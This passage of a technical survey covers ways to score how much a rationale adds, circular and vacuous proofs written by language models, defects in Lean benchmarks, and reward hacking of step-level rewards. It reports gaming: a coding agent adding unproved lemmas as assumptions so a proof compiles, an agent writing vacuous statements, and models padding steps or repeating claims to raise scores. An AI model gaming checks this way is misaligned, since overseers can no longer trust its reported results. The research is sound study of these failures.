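In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead try to strip the rationale of words that give away the answer. They first train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone and measure which words it relies on most across the dataset. A simple model can't do much reasoning, so these words tend to be shortcuts, such as "True" in "The answer is True."

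Another model then rewrites the suspicious words to fit each possible answer. One copy of the rationale might end with "The answer is False," although the question, the supporting facts and the correct answer have not changed. Finally, the researchers train an evaluator on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on patterns that hold in only some of them. Since the suspicious words now point to different answers, the evaluator learns to ignore them.

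The RORA score is the average gain over a second evaluator that sees only the question x:

$$\text{RORA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x, r) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Deleting the suspicious words would be simpler, but the gaps can also reveal the answer. In English, a gap just before the main verb often means a negation was deleted, and Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models can use such clues.

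### How the scores rank empty rationales

Jiang and colleagues compared the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The vacuous rationale is only that he could ride a horse. The researchers also tested the statement "The answer is True", both on its own and added to the human-written facts. The table shows average scores, including one for usable information without RORA's correction for leakage. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

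| Rationale | RQ | LAS | REV | Usable information, uncorrected | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Human-written facts plus the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous sentence | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

The vacuous rationales scored higher than the human-written ones on RQ, LAS and uncorrected usable information, and slightly higher on REV. Only RORA ranked the human-written facts first. Uncorrected usable information uses the same kind of evaluator as RORA, so RORA's correction accounts for the reversal. RORA scores also barely changed when the researchers added the answer to the facts, whereas RQ scores nearly tripled. LAS was undefined for two kinds of rationale because every example leaked, leaving the non-leaking group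 empty.

The order of REV's two scores matters less than the fact that both are close to zero, which means REV measured almost no new information in the human-written facts. REV did much better on ECQA, where Chen and colleagues reported low scores for vacuous rationales. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this, with scores of 0.284 for human-written rationales and 0.013 for vacuous ones.

The format of the answers probably explains much of the difference. Every StrategyQA answer is either true or false, and a sentence saying that Chuck Norris could ride a horse reveals which, so REV's baseline leaves little information for a justification to add. This limit cannot be the only reason the facts scored below zero, because stating the answer outright raised the score to 0.147. REV's evaluator is not given the original question, which may have made the facts harder to use.

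An ECQA answer is one of five phrases, which change with every question. Given only the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator," without the question or the options, an evaluator can't identify which phrase is the answer. A real rationale can help, but so would one that only repeats the question, because the evaluator could then identify the answer as the phrase missing from the question. Jiang and colleagues found that a rationale that only restated the question scored 0.436 on REV, higher than any rationale in their StrategyQA and ECQA comparisons.

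RORA's correction is also incomplete. On ECQA, it scored human-written rationales at 1.30, CoS-E rationales at 0.398 and vacuous rationales at 0.325. A vacuous rationale should score near zero, so RORA evidently still gave some credit for restating the answer. The small gap between the CoS-E and vacuous scores fits Sun and colleagues' finding that most CoS-E rationales add no useful background knowledge.

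### Comparisons with human judgment

Both teams asked crowdworkers whether a rationale supported the answer and, if so, how much information it added beyond the question and the answer. Supporting rationales scored from 0 to 3 on this measure, and the others scored −1.

Chen and colleagues used 230 ECQA questions with rationales from four sources. Workers ranked human-written rationales first, then those from a model that had seen the correct answer, then those from a model that answered before explaining, and last those from a model that explained before answering. The REV metric produced the same order, while the LAS and RQ metrics swapped the last two.

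Jiang and colleagues had workers rate rationales from four models on 229 StrategyQA questions. Rationales from GPT-4 averaged 2.69, GPT-3.5 2.32, Llama2-7B 1.16 and Flan-T5 0.39. RORA and RQ ranked the models in the same order, but LAS put GPT-3.5 first, and REV gave its highest score to Flan-T5, which the workers had rated lowest. For individual rationales, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 is high enough for RORA to help compare large groups of rationales, but too low for it to score a single rationale reliably.

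Neither study asked people to rate the deliberately vacuous rationales. Chen and colleagues excluded these rationales because they had trained the workers to recognize them. The human ratings therefore support the scores as general measures of informativeness, while the evidence on restatement comes mainly from the artificial examples. All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Information gain at each step

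A chain of thought can include useful steps and empty ones, so a single score for the whole text may hide restatement. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, calculate a separate gain for each step. They train a supervisor model to predict the correct answer Y from the reasoning up to step j, written X_j, and compare its predictions before and after the step:

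$$\text{gain}_j = \log p(Y \mid X_j) - \log p(Y \mid X_{j-1})$$

In one test, Llama-3-8B had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y, for whole numbers below 100,000. It got the first two steps right 80% and 98% of the time, but the final addition only 42% of the time. The average gains for the three steps were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so the measure identified the addition as the weak step. A classifier trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct gave all three steps the same score.

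A test on PRM800K is more relevant to restatement. In this dataset, people labeled each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition math problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps include technically valid but poor steps and subtly misleading ones. The average gain was 0.168 for positive steps, 0.058 for negative steps and −0.011 for neutral steps, so steps that contributed nothing scored lower on average than steps that were wrong.

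This is encouraging for finding empty steps, though the neutral label covers more than restatement. Ton and colleagues also excluded the neutral steps when they tested the gain on individual steps. The gain distinguished right from wrong steps with 74% accuracy, compared with 69% for the classifier.

A useful step can show no gain at first. A note that armor is made of metal may not change a model's prediction until the next step adds that metal conducts. Once a model has settled on its answer, a useful check of that answer may also show as little gain as a repetition of it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point where a model settles by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence.

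Leakage is a problem here too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates the importance of each step by generating 50 continuations from it and counting how many reach the same final answer. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, steps that stated the answer were the kind most often found consequential. Such a step strongly affects what follows but may give no reason for the answer.

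### Certainty and correctness

Some researchers measure how much each step reduces a model's uncertainty over all possible answers. *Think or Not?* (2025) defines this general gain and another for the correct answer alone. A step can have a positive general gain and a negative gain for the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and two wrong options 0.3 each. A misleading step changes these to 0.05 for the correct option and 0.9 and 0.05 for the wrong ones. The model's uncertainty falls from 1.57 bits to 0.57, a general gain of 1 bit, while the log-probability of the correct answer falls by 3 bits.

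In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model's uncertainty falls as it gets closer to the correct answer. For 16 open models, they calculated the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the surprisal of the correct answer over the course of each solution. A positive correlation means that the model usually became more certain as it gave the correct answer a higher probability.

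On grade-school math problems, the correlation was −0.53 for the base version of Gemma-2-2B and 0.52 for the version trained to follow instructions. Training generally raised the correlation, but it could still be negative on harder problems. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on the grade-school problems and −0.77 on competition algebra. A larger instruction-trained model, Qwen2.5-14B, still reached 0.73 on the algebra. An increase in a model's confidence after a step is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning unless the model is capable enough for the task.

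### Information gain as a training reward

Training that rewards only final answers doesn't discourage empty steps, so a reward for information gain looks like a natural remedy. *LegalΔ* (2025) builds one for legal reasoning. Its main term is the increase in the log-probability of an answer a when the model has the reasoning r as well as the question q:

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid q, r)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

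A second term rewards reasoning that makes the model more decisive overall. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the model's final boxed answer with the reference answer and uses the log-probability of the reference answer, given the preceding text, as the reward. Partial progress can receive some credit even if the model's own answer was wrong.

Neither formula subtracts a baseline for a vacuous justification. If the reasoning says "so x = 5" just before the boxed answer, and 5 is correct, the reference answer becomes very probable whether or not the earlier steps support it. The reward is then close to an ordinary reward for a correct answer. Rewarding each step separately would at least give little or no reward to a step that repeats an earlier one. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards steps separately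 to discourage models from agreeing with users' mistakes, giving more credit to steps that bring the model closer to the correct answer.

Leakage matters less in a search task, where a document that states the answer may be what the system should find. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search step by how much more the retrieved documents raise the probability of the correct answer than randomly chosen documents do. This comparison controls for any benefit from just having more text.

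*CoME* (2026) compares two reward models for AI agents that operate mobile devices. A specially trained model judged the agents' reasoning with 84.68% accuracy, and a model without this training reached 82.24%. Agents chose the right action 66.98% of the time with the trained model's reward and 66.64% with the other's. A general language model can thus estimate information gain almost as well as a specially trained one. The comparison doesn't measure whether the reward made the agents' reasoning less repetitive.

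A more direct approach, described in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), is to penalize reasoning that keeps returning to the same earlier information. The researchers compared two versions of the penalty because the simpler one could build up excessively in long solutions, which can make rewards fluctuate widely during training. The penalty can also discourage legitimate steps, since long solutions often have to refer back to earlier results.

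### Truth, faithfulness and the choice of reader

A high information score does not mean that a rationale is true. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the question was where you would put a car near your house, and the answer was "driveway." "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 on REV, close to the 0.48 for the sensible human-written explanation. A rationale can also score high on REV by supporting a wrong answer well. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA, an older Google model, only 59%, yet GPT-3's chains of thought had an average score of 0.92 and LaMDA's 0.99. Jiang and colleagues likewise state that RORA does not directly assess factual accuracy.

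The scores are also weak evidence of whether a rationale is faithful to how the model reached its answer. RQ measures how much a rationale helps predict the correct answer, and its calculation doesn't involve the model that wrote the rationale. Simulatability and LAS come closer to measuring faithfulness because they use the model's own answers. But *FRAME* (2022) points out that even a rationale with the best possible score may not explain the model's whole reasoning process.

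Every score also depends on which model is used in place of a reader. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their T5 evaluators with DeBERTa, another language model, the RORA score for the same human-written StrategyQA facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. A much stronger evaluator could lower the score instead. If it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 from the question alone, no rationale could add more than 0.014 bits, however helpful it might be to a person. Current models can answer many of these commonsense questions without a rationale, so a useful evaluator has to be as uncertain about the answer as the intended reader. Removing one premise at a time has a similar limitation, since a model that can already answer the question may not need any of the premises.

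## Circular proofs in mathematics, in prose and in formal code

Circularity can be harder to spot in a mathematical proof than in an argument with two premises, because pages can separate the claim from the premise that repeats it, and every line in between may follow from the one before. To find the circle, a reader has to trace what each step depends on until reaching either something already known or the theorem itself.

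### Tracing one proof

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example. The task was to prove that sides AB and BC of a triangle are together longer than the third side, AC. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the straight segment AC is the shortest route from A to C. It concluded that the route through B, with length AB + BC, must be longer because B does not lie on AC.

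The argument is easy to follow and its conclusion is true, but its dependencies form a loop:

1. The conclusion, AB + BC > AC, depends on the claim that the route through B is longer than the direct route.
2. That claim depends on a general principle, that a straight segment is the shortest route between two points.
3. The principle has to cover routes with a single bend. For a route that bends at B, it amounts to AB + BC > AC, which is the conclusion again.

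The argument is still circular for routes with more bends, because the usual proof that a straight segment is shorter removes one bend at a time, and each removal uses the triangle inequality.

Gemini called the principle an axiom. In a system that adopts it as one, the proof is trivial rather than strictly circular, because the theorem is a special case of the axiom. Most formal systems of geometry prove the theorem from more basic axioms.

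Euclid's proof that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third is not circular. Euclid extends side AB of triangle ABC past B to a point D, so that BD is as long as BC. Then AD is as long as AB and BC together. Triangle BCD has two equal sides, so its angles at C and D are equal. Angle ACD contains angle BCD, so it is larger than the angle at D. In any triangle the longer side is opposite the larger angle, so AD is longer than AC, and therefore AB and BC together are longer than AC. Each fact about angles in this proof has its own proof that doesn't use the theorem.

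### Hidden lemmas, definitions and borrowed results

The conclusion can also enter as a lemma that the proof needs but never states. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, describe a problem about a polynomial P(x, y, z) that keeps its value when xy − z takes the place of z, and also under two similar substitutions. The task was to prove that P depends only on the quantity

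$$t = x^2 + y^2 + z^2 - xyz$$

The model checked that t also keeps its value under all three substitutions. It then concluded that P depends only on t, because the substitutions change neither of them.

That last step doesn't follow. A city's latitude and altitude both stay the same as the Earth turns, but you can't work out its altitude from its latitude. The step needs a lemma that any polynomial unchanged by these substitutions depends only on t, which is the theorem being proved. The algebra before it is correct, but it proves the easy converse, that every polynomial in t satisfies the conditions. The gap is harder to notice because most of the page is correct.

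A proof can also assume the property it is meant to establish. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a model had to show that a relation is a partial order. One requirement is that two different items can't each come before the other. The model treated the relation as a partial order from the start, then argued that it meets this requirement because it has no cycles (chains that lead from an item back to itself). In that setting, having no cycles is equivalent to the requirement.

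A proof of an "if and only if" statement has two halves, and a result that depends on the assumption made in one half may be wrongly reused in the other. Another problem from Guo and colleagues asks for a proof that an infinite geometric sequence can fit inside a certain arithmetic sequence exactly when the arithmetic sequence's step, d, is a rational number. Gemini first supposed that such a geometric sequence exists and deduced that d is positive. It then reused that result in the other half, where it had to prove that the sequence exists, which made the proof circular. One more sentence would repair it, because the problem also states that the smallest term in the two sequences combined is 1, which is where the arithmetic sequence starts, and this already forces d to be positive.

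### How often models write circular proofs

Circular reasoning is a minor cause of failed proofs in all the available counts. Guo and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on RFMDataset, a set of 200 problems ranging from middle school to university level. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each proof and marked which of ten types of error it contained. The models proved between 14% and 59.5% of the statements. The four most common types of error were steps that break a rule of logic, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. Guo and colleagues describe the shares of the other six, including circular reasoning, as relatively low.

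People also graded 240 of the proofs, and their verdicts agreed closely with Gemini's (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they judged only whether each proof was correct, so this doesn't show how accurate the error labels were. The labels also overlap. "Hidden assumption" could describe the missing lemma in the polynomial proof just as well as "circular reasoning" does.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether models did better when prompted to reflect on their errors. In one prompt, they instructed the model to draft a proof, check the logic of every step and fix any mistakes. In another, they instructed it to avoid vague arguments and to prove any non-trivial theorem it used. A third prompt combined the two.

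| Model | No reflection | Check every step | Be rigorous, prove theorems used | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The effects were small and inconsistent. Each model made one attempt per problem, so a one-point change represents only two proofs. None of the prompts mentioned circular reasoning, although the instruction that models prove any theorem they used might have exposed the principle about shortest routes.

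Mahdavi and colleagues had human graders, all former national olympiad medalists or people with doctoral-level training, assess proofs by five models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The proofs covered 455 problems that national teams had proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2009 and 2023, and the best model got 3.8% fully right. Begging the question was one of six faults the graders recorded, and it was more common in geometry than in other subjects. The most common fault for four of the five models was citing invented facts.

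Those scores are now out of date. Kong and colleagues tested mid-2026 models on 245 problems, mostly from university exams, textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. Four of its 94 failed proofs were circular, compared with 11 of 177 for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker model.

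These figures amount to 4.3% and 6.2% of the failures. If they cover one proof per problem, as seems likely from GPT-5.5's scores, about 1.6% of all GPT-5.5's proofs were circular, compared with 4.5% of Intern-S2's. With counts this small, the difference is only suggestive. Kong and colleagues removed problems that models solved consistently, so the rates should be lower on ordinary coursework. More capable models have come out since.

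The counts depend on how the labelers distinguished circular reasoning from unjustified leaps. Kong and colleagues assigned each failure a single type, and unjustified leaps (13 for GPT-5.5 and 41 for Intern-S2) were more common than circular reasoning. A proof that uses a lemma equivalent to the theorem without proving it could fit either type. Graders can also miss circular proofs, since both models accepted a few when they acted as graders.

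### What a proof assistant checks

Writing a proof in Lean rules out the kind of loop in the triangle example. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking, lets a proof use only definitions and results it has already accepted, along with the theorem's own assumptions. A lemma therefore can't depend on the theorem it helps to prove. Someone who translated Gemini's argument into Lean would have to prove the principle about shortest routes from earlier results, leave it as a gap, or add it to the theorem as an assumption.

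Lean marks a gap with the word `sorry` and issues a warning. It gives no warning about an assumption, even in the extreme case:

```lean
theorem t (h : C) : C := h
```

The part in parentheses assumes that C is true and names this assumption h. The C after the colon is the conclusion, and the h at the end is the whole proof. Lean correctly accepts the theorem, because C follows from C. As Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It does not certify that the statement expresses what its author meant or is worth proving.

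An assumption can also be declared outside the theorem. If a file declares C as an axiom, a later theorem can cite the axiom and appear to prove C without assuming anything. A theorem that ends in `sorry` has a similar effect, since later proofs can cite it as though it had a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean problem sets, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers found 398 defects that Lean could confirm mechanically. Half of these were unsound axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released. The count doesn't show how many of the axioms assumed a problem's conclusion. The Lean command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, but not the assumptions in the theorem's own statement.

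Definitions can also make a proof circular. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) translated exercises from a graduate algebra textbook into Lean. One exercise asks for the order of each number in arithmetic modulo 12, meaning the smallest number of copies that add up to a multiple of 12. The order of 2, for instance, is 6. To avoid giving away the answers, they left blanks, followed by a theorem that the answers are correct. They noticed that a solver could fill each blank with "the order of this number". The theorem would become "the order of 2 is the order of 2", and Lean would accept a one-line proof. They wrote a separate script to reject answers of this kind.

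### The plasma proof with 42 assumptions

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) gives the best-documented case of assumptions used in place of proofs. The theorem is about a plasma, a gas of charged particles, in a steady state. Under certain conditions, the particles must be spread evenly through space, their velocities must follow a bell-shaped distribution, the electric field must be zero, and the magnetic field must be the same everywhere.

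On February 28, 2026, Ilin asked Gemini DeepThink what was known about the problem. Over five turns the model wrote a proof that needed no mathematical corrections. Between March 1 and March 10, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code turned the proof into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, proved 111 of the lemmas and showed that 28 others were false as stated. Ilin wrote no code but spent about 50 hours supervising.

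Claude Code's first version was a single file of more than 1,000 lines, with `sorry` at every gap. By the second day, when a lemma was hard to prove, the agent tended to add it to the main theorem as an assumption. This removed the gap and the file compiled, but the theorem was now weaker. Ilin complained that day that the agent kept "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven", and complained again the next day. By March 4 the main theorem had 42 assumptions. Mathematicians call a theorem's assumptions its hypotheses, so Ilin named the problem *hypothesis creep*.

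The number of gaps fell from 25 to 7 on March 3, when proofs arrived from Aristotle. But the count was a poor measure of progress in these days, because turning a lemma into an assumption would have lowered it just as much as proving the lemma. Ilin therefore added a rule to the agent's standing instructions that the goal was an honest theorem with only the assumptions it needed, and that an open gap was better than an unnecessary assumption.

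The agent shortened the list partly by combining 15 scattered conditions, mostly about how the particle density behaves at high speeds, into one bundle, without removing any of the theorem's assumptions. It proved other facts, such as the continuity of the density, as lemmas inside the main proof. On March 7 the general version of the theorem reached zero gaps, but it still assumed the bundled conditions.

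The agent then had to prove that the actual electrical force between particles satisfies the 17 conditions in the bundle by then. The number of gaps jumped to 35 and reached zero again late on March 9. This part took about 4,000 lines and was the hardest of the project, so the agent had been assuming some of the most difficult mathematics in the proof.

The final theorem has 12 assumptions. Two require physical constants to be positive, and four are the equations that define a steady state. The other six restrict the particle density and the magnetic field, for example by requiring them to vary smoothly.

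Ilin describes most of the 42 assumptions as lemmas that the agent should have proved, so the theorem at that stage was mainly conditional rather than circular. But the same habit, taken to its limit, produces the one-line theorem above, and Ilin points out that it could "prove" anything. Ilin attributes the habit to the agent optimizing for code that compiles rather than for a good proof. This resembles training that rewards only final answers, because in both cases the check doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. The evidence comes from one project with one coding agent, although the complete record of prompts and code changes is public.

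### Vacuous theorems

A formal theorem can also be *vacuous*, which is a different fault from assuming the conclusion. A theorem is vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other. For example, "every even prime greater than 10 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes greater than 10. It would still be true if it ended with "is not a perfect square". A theorem is also vacuous if its conclusion is trivial, as in "every prime greater than 10 is either a perfect square or not", where the conclusion holds without the assumptions.

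A theorem that assumes its conclusion is empty even when the assumption is true and the conclusion is a substantial fact. For example, "if √2 is irrational, then √2 is irrational" is empty only because its assumption and conclusion are the same.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found contradictory assumptions in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. One problem involved the smallest period of a sequence, which is the smallest number of places it can shift and still match itself. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period. These numbers include 0, and every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no sequence could meet the requirement. A solver could therefore prove the problem's conclusion without doing any combinatorics. Excluding 0 would remove the contradiction.

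Lee and colleagues measured how often models write vacuous statements when they translate mathematics into Lean. They gave six systems all 1,966 exercises from the algebra textbook and asked for the statements without proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 then compared each Lean file with the original exercise. In the table, the compilation figures show the share of all exercises for which at least part of the output compiled, and the other figures are shares of the files each system produced.

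| System | Compiled | Faithful to the exercise | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 45.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 11.9% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 36.2% | 24.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 21.5% | 25.8% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.4% | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Codex, an agent built on GPT-5 | 95.5% | 51.2% | 4.6% |

Most of the remaining statements were partly faithful or wrong. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts, so they use its labels only to compare systems, not to assess individual exercises.

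A separate search for suspicious patterns in the code found 85 statements from the DeepSeek model whose conclusion was just `True`, compared with 12 from GPT-5 and none from Goedel-Formalizer. The more capable systems had faults that were harder to notice. GPT-5 wrote 54 statements, and Goedel-Formalizer 66, that claim something exists without placing any real condition on it. In another 14 cases, GPT-5 defined a concept from the exercise as `True`, so that any object would satisfy it. The theorem can then look reasonable, because the fault is in the definition.

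Codex uses GPT-5 but also receives Lean's error messages and tries again until the statement compiles or it runs out of attempts. Compared with GPT-5 alone, this more than doubled the share of exercises that compiled, but the share of faithful statements rose by only about six percentage points, and the share of vacuous ones rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. This may be because making a statement vacuous is an easy way to get it to compile, as adding an assumption was in the plasma project. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they caution that the two systems are not directly comparable.

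Defects in formal statements can raise benchmark scores, because a vacuous problem is easy to solve, or lower them, because a false one can't be solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

### Which checks catch an assumed conclusion

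Several checks can detect a vacuous theorem, but most miss an assumed conclusion. The table compares how well three checks detect the faults described so far.

| Fault | Find an example that satisfies every assumption | Swap in an arbitrary conclusion | Have an expert read the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions contradict each other | Catches it | Catches it if the proof uses the contradiction | Can catch it |
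| The conclusion is trivial | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| An assumption is a lemma that needs proof | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| An assumption is the conclusion | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |

If some object satisfies all the assumptions at once, they can't contradict each other. Ilin added a theorem of this kind on March 10, after reviewers on a forum for Lean users suggested it. The theorem shows that all 12 assumptions hold for a plasma with evenly spread particles, a bell-shaped distribution of velocities and no electric or magnetic field.

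This is also the kind of plasma that the main theorem's conclusion describes, so the example would have satisfied the conclusion too if the agent had added it as a thirteenth assumption. Likewise, any situation in which C is true satisfies the only assumption of `theorem t`. Most of the earlier 42 assumptions would also have passed the check, as long as they were true of this plasma.

Replacing a proof's conclusion with an unrelated statement can reveal contradictory assumptions. Such assumptions prove everything, so a proof that relies on the contradiction still works after the swap. In the CombiBench problem, a solver could use Lean's `exfalso` command, which replaces any goal with a falsehood. If the assumptions prove a falsehood, they contradict each other. The swap misses contradictions that the original proof doesn't use, so it is more thorough to search for any proof of a falsehood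 from the assumptions alone.

In `theorem t`, replacing the C after the colon with an unrelated statement P breaks the proof, because h is evidence for C and not for P. A genuine theorem would fail in the same way, so this test does not reveal the circularity. Replacing C with P everywhere, including in the assumption, does reveal it, because the proof still compiles and therefore uses nothing about C. This variant works only when the assumption repeats the conclusion word for word, so it would miss an equivalent assumption in different words.

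Removing assumptions one at a time doesn't help much either, for the same reason it misses the conductor argument about the suit of armor.

Someone who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement and decide whether each assumption belongs there or needs a proof. Lee and colleagues require two people for every exercise. A contributor rewrites it as a self-contained statement and prepares the Lean version, then a maintainer compares the two. They found this the slowest part of the work, and 430 of the 1,966 exercises had passed by the time of their report.

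Reviewers also miss errors. In the plasma project, neither Ilin nor the agent noticed in ten days that a smoothness condition was stricter than they intended. Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Lean's main mathematical library, saw the problem immediately after the announcement, in the only line he had checked. The code required functions to be *analytic*, which is stronger than having derivatives of every order, so the theorem applied to fewer plasmas than it appeared to. Finding an example that met the condition would not have revealed this, because the bell-shaped distribution is analytic.

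Language models can help as second readers. Claude Opus 4.7 found that a statement one of Lee's team had written by hand gave the inverses of a product's factors in the wrong order. Ilin had a model play a hostile reviewer, and it pointed out false and unnecessary assumptions. But models can also raise false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. It did worst on mistakes in problem statements and on translation errors, the category that includes contradictory assumptions.

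An unexpectedly easy proof is another warning sign. Aristotle once solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems with a trivial proof, which revealed that the formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask.

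## How repeated claims raise ratings of reasoning

Suppose a justification is scored by the share of its steps that are valid. If two of its four steps are valid, it scores 50%. The writer then adds four sentences that each restate an earlier one. Each restatement is trivially valid because it follows from the sentence it repeats, so six of the eight steps are now valid and the score rises to 75%. The two invalid steps remain, and the reader has no new reason to accept the conclusion.

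More generally, if k of n steps are valid, adding r restatements changes the score to

$$\text{score} = \frac{k + r}{n + r}$$

which gets closer to 100% with every repetition. Sixteen restatements would bring the example to 90%.

Scoring a chain of reasoning by its weakest step prevents repeated claims from raising its rating. Suppose a checker gives four steps scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, for an average of 0.55. Adding four restatements that score 0.99 each raises the average to 0.77, but the lowest score is still 0.2. Multiplying the scores also works, because multiplying by a number below 1 can't raise the product.

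These rules protect only against added restatements. A restatement that replaces a weak premise can still raise the lowest score, as the paraphrase did in the wooden table example. The argument about armor and knights has no weak step.

### Training against step scores

Averages of this kind matter most when developers train a model to raise them. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and developers can use its scores as feedback in reinforcement learning. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried several ways of turning step scores into a reward for a math model with 7 billion parameters. One was

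$$\text{reward} = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the process reward model accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. With y fixed, going from two valid steps out of four to six out of eight would add 0.1 to the reward.

Under one reward formula, the model learned to split simple operations into large numbers of tiny steps. Its reward rose steadily during training, but its accuracy was the lowest among the four formulas compared. The tiny steps did not necessarily repeat anything, so this is evidence about padding more than restatement. Another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its entire solution into one step, which could then score one out of one.

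The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that other groups have seen both patterns. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model whose reward was the sum of its step scores. The model wrote more and more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and avoided the riskier work of solving the problem. The paper proposes giving credit according to the lowest-scoring step instead. But the reward model also gave high scores to some meaningless steps, and taking the minimum can't correct those scores.

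*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the clearest case of repetition in training. The model being trained was a grader that wrote critiques of other models' answers, and part of its reward depended on how closely its critiques matched human ones. Late in training, it began writing the same critique over and over. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final verdicts fell. The researchers then added an initial check for repeated arguments to the prompt used to compare critiques.

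*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether step graders notice circular steps. GPT-4o rewrote correct math solutions so that each contained a particular kind of fault. In 758 of the 6,216 test cases, the fault was circular logic, which the paper defines as reasoning that loops back to an earlier step. These loops are usually longer than a single restated premise. The scores below combine performance on good and bad steps, and random guessing gets about 50.

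| Grader | Circular steps | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| Proprietary language models, average | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Open language models, average | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| Open process reward models, average | 52.9 | 50.5 |

The process reward models, which are built only to score steps, were barely better than chance. Some accepted almost everything. ReasonEval-7B judged 95.5% of the good steps correctly but only 21.2% of the bad ones. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, but *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models still often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One cause is that their training data contains far more good steps than bad ones, since even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first serious error. This leniency should favor restatements even more than errors, because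 a restatement may contain nothing false.

### Counting claims in longer texts

Measures of factual accuracy can have the same weakness. The widely used FActScore splits a text into short claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can raise this share by repeating claims, without knowing more. One model wrote, for example, that Adil Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad, and is a player in a football league.

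The Core paper trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, a much older and weaker one, to write biographies in two bad styles. In one, the model made trivial claims, and in the other it repeated the claims most likely to be true. The table shows the scores with and without Core, the paper's correction.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
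| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.35% |

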